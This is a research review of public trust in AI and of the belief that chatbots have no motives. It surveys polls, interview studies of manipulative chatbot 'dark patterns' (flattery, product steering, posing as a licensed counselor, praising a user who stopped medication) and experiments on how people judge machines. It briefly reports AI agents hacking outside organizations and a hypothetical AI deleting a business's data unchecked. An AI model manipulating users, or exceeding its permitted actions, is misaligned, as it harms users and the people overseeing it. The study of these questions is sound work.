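Pew's closest question, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Of the 5,119 US adults surveyed from February 17 to 23, 2026, 59% had little or no confidence (38% answered "not too much" and 21% "none"), and 8% had quite a bit or a great deal. In a similar question from September 2025, reported in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 46% disagreed that they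 trusted tech companies to develop AI responsibly, and 27% agreed.

CNN's question is the more useful one here, because a company can be irresponsible through carelessness alone, while people who doubt that it will do what is best for its users are doubting whose interests it serves. On that evidence, few Americans think the people behind AI have nothing to gain from it. But their suspicions are fairly general. Someone can believe that AI companies want power, or want to replace workers, without expecting a chatbot to recommend the more expensive of two flights.

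These figures are also American. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), distrust of AI brands is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't) averaged about 50 points.

### From distrusting the company to doubting the answer

Distrust of AI companies has not stopped people from using their products. In Pew surveys from August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies on AI. Over the same period, chatbot use rose from 33% of adults to 49%, although Pew slightly changed the wording of the question about chatbot use.

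People are also skeptical of AI's answers in general. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could hardly ever or only sometimes trust information from AI, while 51% used AI to research things. At least 27% of Americans must therefore have used AI for research while holding this view.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller minimum overlap for distrust of companies. Pew found that 59% of adults lack confidence and 49% use chatbots, so at least 8% must do both. In principle, most people who distrust AI companies could be non-users. There are some signs of this. Among the non-users in Pew's survey, 45% gave not trusting chatbots to be accurate as a major reason. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), daily AI users were more likely to trust an AI company's chief executive on regulation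 than their member of Congress, by 44% to 34%. Among all adults, Congress led by 34% to 26%. A national figure for distrust may therefore overstate how wary chatbot users are.

It is also consistent to use a source one distrusts. Someone who thinks chatbots are right only some of the time can use one to find leads and then check them. In a KFF poll that ABC News also reports, 56% of people who regularly get health information from chatbots were confident that they could tell true from false. If they are right, their general distrust does them little harm. But they were assessing themselves, and the ability to spot false statements would not necessarily protect them from commercial steering that uses true ones.

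Polls about chatbots' answers don't separate errors from slant, either. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information. A voter who thinks chatbots invent facts would give the same reply as one who thinks they favor one party. In the Washington AI Network survey, 44% of adults said they were likely to use a chatbot to fact-check a political candidate, and 33% to ask it which candidate best matched their views. People who do that are treating the chatbot as an impartial judge. The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and impartial than people, might explain why they do so while distrusting its maker.

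These poll figures don't show whether distrust of a company carries over to its chatbot's answers, because none of them links a person's opinion of the company to how far that same person believed a particular answer. Experiments that change what people believe about an AI and then measure their reactions come closer to testing this.

People's accounts show that how they use AI can be at odds with what they say they believe about it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use language models for emotional or social purposes, conducted from May 18 to 22, 2026. In the comments published in Elon University's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), one respondent calls AI a technology product without real thoughts or feelings that "is just telling me what I want to hear". The same person, isolated by poor health, relies on it to meet their social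 needs. This respondent has noticed sycophancy and accepts it. Another values AI because it isn't "afraid to hurt my feelings" and tells them things as they need to hear them. That respondent infers that AI is candid because it lacks a motive to be otherwise, although a model that developers have trained on people's preferences may be less candid than a friend.

### What people notice when they see the answers

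Interviews about specific answers can show what polls leave out. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to "dark patterns" in chatbots. In web design, the term means a layout that tricks or pressures people, such as a hidden button for opting out. Shi and colleagues apply it to any manipulative or deceptive way a chatbot steers users in conversation, whether or not somebody designed it, and they don't attribute intent to the model.

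They drew up 11 types from earlier research and 482 reported incidents, and wrote a short scenario for each. Every scenario had a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same user. In one, a user asks which color of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colors, but the manipulative one also lists night lights with their prices. In another, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulates them, while the neutral one is sympathetic and urges them to speak to a professional.

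The researchers interviewed 34 regular users over Zoom for 60 to 90 minutes each. The recruitment notice didn't mention manipulation. For each pair of replies, the interviewer first asked whether anything in either one felt manipulative or deceptive. If the participant said no, the interviewer explained the dark pattern, and then asked which reply they preferred, how it made them feel and who was responsible.

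Recognition varied widely between the types:

| Dark pattern | What the manipulative reply did | Participants who recognized it (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual | 31 |
| Brand favoritism | Added products to advice about lighting | 31 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counselor | 29 |
| Interaction padding | Explained a simple coding error at great length | 19 |
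| Excessive flattery | Gave an inflated guess at the user's IQ | 17 |
| Opaque training data | Summarized a paywalled article | 15 |

The paper gives two recognition rates that don't agree. One is 83%, or 310 of 374 cases, and the other is 68%, or an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns per participant. The higher rate may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the pattern. For example, 17 participants recognized flattery, but the later analysis of preferences covers 25 who did. If the higher rate does include these people, the lower one is the better estimate of what participants saw for themselves.

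Even that is probably higher than in ordinary use. Participants saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, and after the first scenario they knew the interviewer would ask about manipulation. They were all under 30, and many studied computing or design. The scripted product list was also easy to spot, unlike the omissions and one-sided praise Wu and colleagues found in the booking chatbot.

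People noticed a pattern mostly when something bothered them, such as a fake license number, a political slant, a prying question or an answer that wasted their time. When they missed one, it was often because the behavior seemed normal for a chatbot, and they took flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. Some were focused on the task and satisfied once they had their answer.

A few participants came close to saying that AI has no motives. One described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left "no room for deception or manipulation". Another, shown the flattering IQ estimate, would have assumed that the AI was right and that they belonged in the top 1 or 2%. Shi and colleagues link such reactions to a poor understanding of AI, and both participants had rated their own understanding low. Across all participants, however, self-rated understanding was not consistently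 related to how much misbehavior people recognized.

Other interviews fit a different explanation, which is that people missed the manipulation because they had nothing to compare the answer with. One participant found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming, and felt deceived only after reading the more careful reply. The study shows that some people overlook manipulation because they think of AI as objective, but it can't show how often this happens, because it had only 34 participants and their reasons overlapped.

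People still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where the researchers counted them as having recognized the pattern. They did so in 8 of 25 cases for flattery but only 1 of 31 for brand favoritism. One participant didn't entirely believe the IQ estimate but still liked getting a definite, high number.

### Whom people blame

Participants in the interviews disagreed about who was responsible, and their answers changed with the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 blamed nobody. When it gave academic references that it seemed to have made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Perhaps participants saw the pretense of holding a license as something a company planned or allowed, and the invented references as a malfunction. In the flattery scenario, 6 participants held the user responsible, one of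 them reasoning that users "just blindly trust" the system. Some thought the company's disclaimers made its responsibility unclear.

Shi and colleagues report that participants who noticed a manipulation and saw it as deceptive often blamed deliberate design, while those who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. Thinking about the company's motives could help people notice manipulation, but people could equally notice something wrong first and then look for somebody who had a reason to do it. The study can't show which came first, because the interviewer asked about responsibility only after showing the replies.

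The mock jurors' answers also hint that blame for an AI doesn't automatically pass to the company behind it. After the jurors had divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the person using it. Part of this is rescaling, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could correct for rescaling, the victim or user still took on more than a proportional share.

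Some jurors treated the AI system as a culprit separate from the company that runs it. One gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company because it wasn't directly involved in the deletion. People can therefore see an AI as an agent without suspecting the company behind it, even though the company has a commercial interest.

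### After the hacking incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computer systems, which might have changed what people think AI wants. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Pew had found 63% in February, before the incidents. The polls are only loosely comparable, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, but nothing suggests a large increase.

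About 8 in 10 adults in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some may fear that AI will pursue its own goals, and others may distrust the people who would otherwise be in charge of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported views about policy, finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

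A more direct test would be to repeat Verasight's question about intentions, which was asked almost a year before the incidents. Even if the answers changed a lot, people might not be more vigilant in everyday use. News that an AI agent broke into a company's network gives people a reason to worry about what such agents can do, but no particular reason to wonder whether their own chatbot is flattering them.

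## Why advice from a machine seems impartial

People may see AI as impartial because of the machine heuristic or the related idea that machines lack selfish motives. Much of the research on both predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those earlier experiments used booking agents, news algorithms and hiring software, which people knew less well than they know chatbots today.

### The machine heuristic

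The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the heuristic in 2008, in a model of how people judge information online. According to the summary in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022), people can't check everything they read, so they rely on cues. A sign that they are dealing with a machine, such as a byline naming an algorithm, makes them think of qualities they associate with machines, including objectivity and freedom from ideology, and so they trust the information more.

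Knowing that a judgment comes from a machine can make people trust it more or less. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. They studied software that moderates online content and found that people who distrust other people tend to be more positive about machines. To such people, a machine may seem impartial mainly because no person appears to be involved.

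Before Yang and Sundar published a dedicated scale for the heuristic in 2024, studies measured it with a handful of statements. Wischnewski and Krämer, for example, asked people how far they agreed that when a machine does a job, the work is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate. The average answer was 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the skeptical side of the midpoint. Two of these statements are about bias and two are about competence. None is about whether the machine has intentions or whether someone is directing it, so a high score reflects only part of the belief that AI has no motives.

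In an early test of the heuristic, Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, asked 160 people to book a flight through a chat agent, which was either a machine or a human. The agent found a flight and then asked for a credit card number. People were more willing to give it to the machine than to the human, but only if they already believed strongly in the heuristic. These believers were no more willing than anyone else to give the number to a human, so they weren't simply more trusting in general. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* explains that participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do with their own card.

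Sundar suggested that people may expect a machine not to gossip or misuse their data. He also warned that the people who run the machine could exploit this trust.

### News with an algorithm's byline

Wischnewski and Krämer recruited 477 people to read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany. People wrote both versions, but the researchers told some readers that a news algorithm had written the article and told others that a journalist had. They analyzed the 394 readers who had an opinion on the issue. On average, these readers found the article about equally trustworthy under either byline.

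The average conceals opposite reactions. In the regression the researchers published, a journalist's byline changes an article's trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, by

0.95 − 0.22 × h

where h is the reader's score for the machine heuristic. For a reader with the average score of 3.79, this comes to only about 0.1 points. A complete skeptic (h = 1) would trust the journalist more by about 0.7 points, while a complete believer (h = 7) would trust the algorithm more by about 0.6. This may help explain why an earlier meta-analysis of 12 comparisons between human and automated news, which Wischnewski and Krämer cite, found no clear preference.

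The algorithm's byline also reduced the extra trust readers gave to an article they agreed with. This counts against the idea that people become less critical whenever a machine confirms their opinion, although a newspaper article is less personal than a chatbot's praise.

Whether a person or an AI is named as the source may matter less now that AI is familiar. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet making a factual claim, posted by either a journalist or an AI news bot. Who posted it had no overall effect on how credible, objective or accurate people found it. People who believed in the machine heuristic gave higher ratings overall, and who posted the tweet mattered only among them. Perhaps the measure of belief in the heuristic partly captures a general readiness to trust sources, though Sundar and Kim's results don't fit that explanation.

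### Bad offers from an AI

Believing that a machine is accurate is different from believing that it has nothing to gain. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) came closer to testing the second belief by comparing how consumers responded to offers from an AI and from a human. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more likely to buy and were more satisfied if it came from an AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more favorably to a human.

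Garvey and colleagues illustrate this with Uber, which uses machine learning to set prices. A customer takes a ride downtown and finds that the trip back costs three times as much. According to their findings, the customer will be more willing to pay, and to use Uber again, if an AI set the price than if a person did. If the trip back is surprisingly cheap, a person who set the price would earn more goodwill than an AI would.

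Garvey and colleagues argue that people who get a surprising offer look for the intention behind it. A high price from a person seems selfish and a low one seems kind. People see weaker intentions in an AI, and the researchers report that this is why they are less angry about its high prices and less grateful for its low ones.

Consumers gave an AI less credit than a person for a good offer, which is important evidence for this explanation. If they simply liked AI, or trusted it to calculate prices correctly, they should have welcomed a bargain from it at least as warmly as one from a person.

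Garvey and colleagues also varied how human the AI seemed. People responded more favorably to a better-than-expected offer from a service robot when it had a human body shape and facial features than when it looked like a machine. They saw stronger intentions in the humanlike robot and gave it more credit for the good offer. By the same logic, a humanlike AI should get more of the blame for a bad one.

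Consumers' leniency toward AI gives companies a reason to exploit the belief that it has no motives. Garvey and colleagues advise marketers to have an AI announce price increases, cancellations and rejections, and a human deliver good news. They also call this leniency a "blind spot" and question whether companies should use AI to get around people's resistance to poor offers.

Some of that leniency is reasonable, because a formula that raises everyone's fare at rush hour isn't aimed at any one customer. But Uber chose the formula and collects the fare, so a customer who excuses the price because a machine set it overlooks the company's interest.

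The customers in this research could tell that an offer was worse than they expected. The results therefore show how people react to a disadvantage they have noticed, not whether they would detect a hidden one, such as a commission that an airline pays a booking site.

### Discrimination without prejudice

People are also less angry at a machine than at a person for treating others unfairly. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of this. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of applications rated women lower than men. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning AI system.

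In the first study, 230 people rated the screener on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 54 for prejudice and 51 for objectivity, and the human 72 and 25. They had just read that the AI systematically rated women lower, but they still rated it about twice as objective as a person who did the same thing. The objectivity score reflected whether they thought the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. Software can meet that description and still discriminate if the data it learned from reflect past discrimination.

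The second study, with 770 people, tested whether the AI's apparent lack of prejudice explained the weaker outrage. Participants rated their outrage at 61 when the screener was an AI and 73 when it was human. They also rated the AI 15.3 points less prejudiced than the human. Across participants, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying 15.3 by 0.85 gives 13 points, which is enough to account for the whole gap of about 12 points in outrage.

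This calculation, called a mediation analysis, has a weakness. The researchers assigned the screener at random, but not how prejudiced participants thought it was. Some participants may have called the screener prejudiced because they were already outraged.

As with Garvey's offers, people gave less credit as well as less blame when a machine was involved. In another study, participants rated a company that achieved gender equality less favorably if an algorithm had done the screening (42) than if a human had (51). The lack of a motive also made the company seem less liable for discrimination. When 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing for intentional discrimination, they rated the company's liability at 49 if it had used an algorithm and 67 if it had used a person. The law requires intent, so the men had some reason to distinguish the cases, but the company ran the screening either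 way.

Bigman and colleagues don't call this reaction irrational, and a hiring algorithm probably doesn't dislike women. But their participants didn't think it was free of prejudice. Their average ratings were near the middle of the scale, which means they saw less motive in the machine than in the person. That is a weaker belief than thinking the machine had no motive.

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 Americans descriptions of actions such as hiring decisions, surveillance and accidents, and randomly varied whether a human or a machine was responsible. Participants judged machines mainly by how much harm resulted, but judged humans by both harm and intention, usually assuming that a person had either fully intended the result or hardly intended it at all.

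People were more forgiving of humans than machines in accidents, but less forgiving of humans when an action looked deliberate. They judged humans more harshly for unfairness, mostly because they saw more intention in what humans did. They judged machines more harshly for physical harm, and differences in perceived intention did not explain this.

People who judge a machine by its results can still hold it to account when those results are visible. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, they don't excuse it for seeming well-intentioned. Advice that steers people for commercial gain is harder to judge this way because it rarely does visible harm.

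### What people know about the machine's maker

Learning who made an AI can lead people to see a motive behind its decisions. In another of their studies, Bigman and colleagues told 783 people that a hiring process at Amazon had discriminated against women. Some read that a human was responsible, and some that an algorithm was. Others read that an algorithm was responsible and also learned about the company that programmed it, which was either hostile to women or run by women and known for equal pay.

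| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from a company run by women | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When people knew that the programmers worked for a sexist company, they saw as much prejudice in the algorithm as in a person and were just as outraged. This is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis, because the researchers controlled what people learned. It isn't conclusive, since some participants may have been angry at the company. But it suggests that people can easily connect a machine to its maker's motives when somebody tells them about those motives.

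In the experiments reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked people about companies that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking that they followed ethical rules. In the bank study, 299 participants rated the AI 3.02 out of 7 for ulterior motives and the human 4.36. They also viewed the bank more favorably when it used the AI, and a mediation analysis linked this to the lower suspicion.

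That comparison was somewhat unfair to the human. In most of the experiments, the human was an executive at the company, and participants read that executives' pay depended on its profits. The human therefore had a stated reason to ignore the rules, and the AI did not.

In a further experiment with 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put money ahead of ethics.

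| Who checked the rules | Ulterior motives, no information about the past | Ulterior motives, past profit-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.89 | 4.84 |
| Human executive | 3.64 | 5.34 |

Nyilasy and colleagues expected this news to remove the AI's advantage. It didn't, and they concluded that people have a deep-seated belief that humans are more prone to ulterior motives. But the news raised suspicion of the AI by almost two points, much more than the difference between the AI and the executive. People suspected an AI with a bad record more than an executive whose past they knew nothing about, so whatever they first assumed about machines didn't keep them from becoming suspicious when they had a reason to.

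*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Farmer and Harding, 2026) reports that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product when an AI recommends it than when a human does. The impression that an AI is impartial seems to depend on the seller's interest not being obvious.

### Humanlike chatbots and their disclaimers

Chatbots write like people, which could make them seem more capable of having motives. Bigman and colleagues tested a similar idea by describing the same hiring algorithm to 737 people in two ways. One description compared it to a person who forms tastes and opinions, and the other called it a tool that does calculations. People rated the humanlike version 60 for prejudice on a scale from 0 to 100, and the tool 46.

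They were equally outraged at both, with averages of about 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel out: people see more of a motive in a humanlike machine, but they also trust it more and forgive it more easily. Users might likewise see a friendly chatbot as more capable of wanting something from them, yet still excuse more of its misbehavior.

Chatbots sometimes tell users that, as AI programs, they have no opinions or feelings. This resembles the researchers' description of a tool, so it may make people less likely to see motives in the chatbot. The effect could be weaker when the statement comes from the chatbot itself, because users may treat it as boilerplate.

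A disclaimer of this kind can also be accurate and still mislead. The booking site's chatbot may have no preference between airlines, but the company that runs the site does.

Chatbots make recommendations even if they say they have no opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations, and the human advisers did so in 33% of theirs. A user who has heard that chatbots have no opinions may take such a suggestion for a neutral calculation.

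### Aversion to algorithms

Many people prefer not to take advice from a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject algorithms that are more accurate than humans and lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human after a mistake. If this were the usual reaction, the belief that AI has no motives would do little harm, because few people would trust a chatbot much.

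In a study of 458 people, Bigman and colleagues found that participants were initially more outraged at a company that screened job applications with an algorithm than at one that used a person. When they then learned that the company had discriminated, their outrage rose less if an algorithm was responsible, and they ended up about equally outraged at both companies. The algorithm's lack of a motive had reduced their anger about the discrimination, but their dislike of automated hiring offset this.

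Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. On a scale from 0 (a human) to 100 (an AI), answers averaged 47 for enforcing existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be, so people leaned toward the human in both cases. When they explained their answers in their own words, 35% of those considering enforcement and 18% of those considering decisions mentioned that an AI lacks ulterior motives. Nobody had suggested this idea to them, so a fair number of people seem to think of it on their own.

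People can avoid machines and still believe that machines have no motives, because they often avoid them for other reasons. They may think that software can't understand an unusual case or feel compassion. Bigman and colleagues point out that impartiality itself can put people off, since a system that treats everyone the same may seem to ignore what makes each person different. A patient might want a human doctor for this reason and still assume that a chatbot has no interest in which medicine they take.

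### Conversations with current chatbots

In most of the studies so far, people read about a machine without talking to it, but Maier and colleagues tested live conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a human adviser, and a third decided without advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to an AI or a person.

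On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the AI higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness (5.64 and 4.35) and rationality (5.82 and 4.45). One of the four trust questions was about whether the adviser was loyal and had motives in the participant's best interest. But people may have trusted the AI more because its advice was more thorough, rather than because of a belief about machines. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons.

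When asked about manipulation, however, people hardly suspected either adviser of it, and the small difference between the AI (1.41) and the humans (1.58) could easily be chance. Neither adviser had anything to gain from the donation, so there was little to suspect. Testing whether people are less suspicious of an AI would require an adviser who benefits from the decision.

Donations didn't differ significantly either. They averaged £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice. Greater trust in the AI did not give it more influence over how much people donated.

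In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants chatted with human persuaders without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. About half thought they were talking to an AI. The persuaders succeeded about as often with these participants (51%) as with those who thought they were talking to a person (47%). The researchers didn't control what participants believed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that seeming to be a machine makes a persuader more effective.

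One result from Maier and colleagues does fit the machine heuristic. The more rational people found the AI, the less manipulative they thought it was, with a correlation of −0.40, compared with only −0.04 for human advisers. People seem to take rationality in a machine as a sign of good faith, but they evidently accept that a person, such as a good salesperson, can be both rational and manipulative. The researchers compared 45 such pairs of correlations, and only this difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The finding needs to be replicated with an AI that has something to sell.

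## Experiments that tell people what the AI wants

In most of those experiments, participants relied on what they already assumed about machines. Researchers can also supply the assumption by giving everyone the same AI, telling different people different things about what it wants, and seeing whether their responses differ.

### One chatbot with three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told people what a mental-health support chatbot wanted. Pataranutaporn says in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the idea came from the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill can help patients who believe in it.

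The researchers randomly divided 310 people into three groups. One group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it had good intentions and cared about their well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to it for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. For 160 people, the chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, and for the other 150 it was a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules. Afterwards, participants said what they thought the chatbot's motive was and rated the chatbot on several statements.

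MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the people who read that the chatbot cared believed the description, compared with 79% of those who read that it had no motives and 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. Liu suggests that the negative description prompted people to form their own opinion. The 79% is hard to interpret because every group read a description, and many people in that group may already have thought that a chatbot has no motives.

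With GPT-3, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

| Rating | Told it was manipulative | Told it had no motives | Told it cared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.81 | 4.59 | 5.13 |
| Empathetic | 3.88 | 4.15 | 5.24 |
| Effective in giving mental-health advice | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.52 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 3.83 | 3.89 | 4.83 |

People who read that the chatbot had no motives trusted it more than those who read that it was manipulative, but they thought its advice was hardly any better. The caring description produced the highest ratings on every measure. Its lead over "no motives" in trust could be due to chance, by a rough calculation, but its lead in empathy and effectiveness is probably real. So believing that an AI has no motives is not the most trusting attitude toward it. This fits Sperber and colleagues' account, in which indifference can make a source unreliable.

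The differences are much larger when people are grouped by what they ended up believing. Those who concluded that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness 2.38, compared with 4.37 for those who saw no motive and 5.17 for those who thought it cared. This is weaker evidence, though, because a frustrating conversation could have made people think the chatbot was both malicious and untrustworthy.

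The descriptions made almost no difference to the ratings of ELIZA. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7, and the group told it was manipulative rated it slightly higher than the others did. Perhaps a program has to seem clever before people can believe it wants anything. Or ELIZA may have been so repetitive and nonsensical that its ratings had no room to fall. If the first explanation is right, descriptions should matter more for current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3. But people now have years of experience with chatbots, so a sentence or two from a researcher may persuade them less.

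### How the conversations changed

The descriptions may also have affected what the chatbot wrote. A language model continues the text it receives, so a hostile user tends to get a cooler reply. Pataranutaporn and colleagues scored how positive or negative each message was with two automatic tools. When people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative during the conversation.

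MIT News describes a positive drift among people who thought the chatbot cared, but the published figures support this less well. The chatbot's messages became more positive according to both tools, but the trend was statistically significant with only one of them, and the users' messages showed no clear change. The negative drift was more consistent but small, at most a tenth of a point over an average conversation on a scale from −1 to 1. With ELIZA, neither belief produced a clear drift.

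Because of this loop, participants talked to the same chatbot but didn't all read the same replies, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect real differences in the conversations. Ed Finn, one of the researchers, told ASU News that "mistrust breeds deeper mistrust" and that treating every AI with suspicion will create antagonistic relationships. That concern is reasonable if the chatbot is trying to help, but if it is steering the user toward a product, noticing that seems worth a slightly less friendly conversation.

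The study measured trust and ratings but did not test whether people caught bad advice. The researchers didn't plant any wrong or slanted advice in the conversations, and their survey didn't include a question about whether participants had noticed any. People who read that the chatbot had no motives may have been right to trust it more than those who read that it was malicious, since the researchers had made up the malicious motive.

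In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate model 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The researchers didn't tell participants what the model wanted, so the experiment doesn't test the belief that AI has no motives. But it shows that people can keep accepting bad advice over a series of conversations if nothing reveals that it was bad.

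### Machines, tools and companions

Outside experiments, people are rarely told what a chatbot's motives are. They are more likely to hear that it is a useful tool or a friend. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested such messages on 470 Americans without expertise in AI (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). Some participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The others watched no video.

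The videos were based on Dennett's stances. The machine video took the physical stance, which explains behavior by the mechanism that produces it. The tool video took the design stance and explained what the models are good for, and the companion video took the intentional stance. Participants then rated how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, including remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

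On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They rated a second set of capacities, which Chen and colleagues call emotional but which includes intentions, free will and beliefs, at 2.15, compared with 1.62. So the companion video probably made people somewhat more willing to see intentions in a language model, but most still saw little sign of them.

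The machine and tool videos didn't lower these ratings compared with no video. Ratings of the emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale without a video, so telling these people that a language model has no mind would mostly have repeated what they already thought.

The videos did affect trust. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in language models' output at 4.31 out of 7, and those who watched the tool video at 4.77, with the other two groups in between. This somewhat supports the idea that people are warier of AI when they see more of a mind in it. But the tool video was about tasks that language models do well, which could raise trust by itself.

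Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had people read one of two descriptions of Jackie, a real companion chatbot on Replika, and then talk with it for 15 minutes. One description attributed Jackie's warmth to "deep mind and emotion", and the other said there was no mind or emotion behind it. Afterward, people who had read the first description were somewhat more open to the idea of feeling in step with Jackie, but no more likely to think that its company could enrich them. Banks and Li didn't measure trust.

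Chen and colleagues measured reliance as well as trust. In August 2025 they ran an experiment with the same videos and 604 new participants, who used language models at most twice a week. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then said the government had banned diving there, and then recommended guided dives.

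Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups' averages were all between 74% and 77%. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers, compared with 85% across all groups. So they were more discerning, like Clara in the earlier example, rather than simply more suspicious of everything.

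This is the best evidence that thinking of AI as a machine protects people, but the protection is narrow. By design, Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so doubting them didn't help participants find the truth, and they got about 45% of the questions right in both cases. An attentive reader can also spot a contradiction, but a booking chatbot that praises the sponsored flight and omits the price may not contradict itself. The machine video seems to have made people check the message more carefully, but nothing suggests that it made them think about who might benefit from the answer.

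The machine video also explained how language models produce text, so viewers may have expected that an answer could sound fluent and still make no sense. Just telling people that a chatbot is "only a machine" might not have the same effect.

### Autonomy, sentience and the choice of words

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion had goals of its own. It turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until someone needed another calculation.

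People accepted these descriptions. In the first experiment, they rated the autonomous Corion 75 out of 100 for autonomy, which included deciding its own goals, and rated the other version 12. In the second experiment, the researchers described Corion as either sentient (able to sense and feel) or not. People rated the sentient version about 37 points higher for autonomy, although the description was about sensations and moods. People who think an AI has feelings may therefore assume it has aims too.

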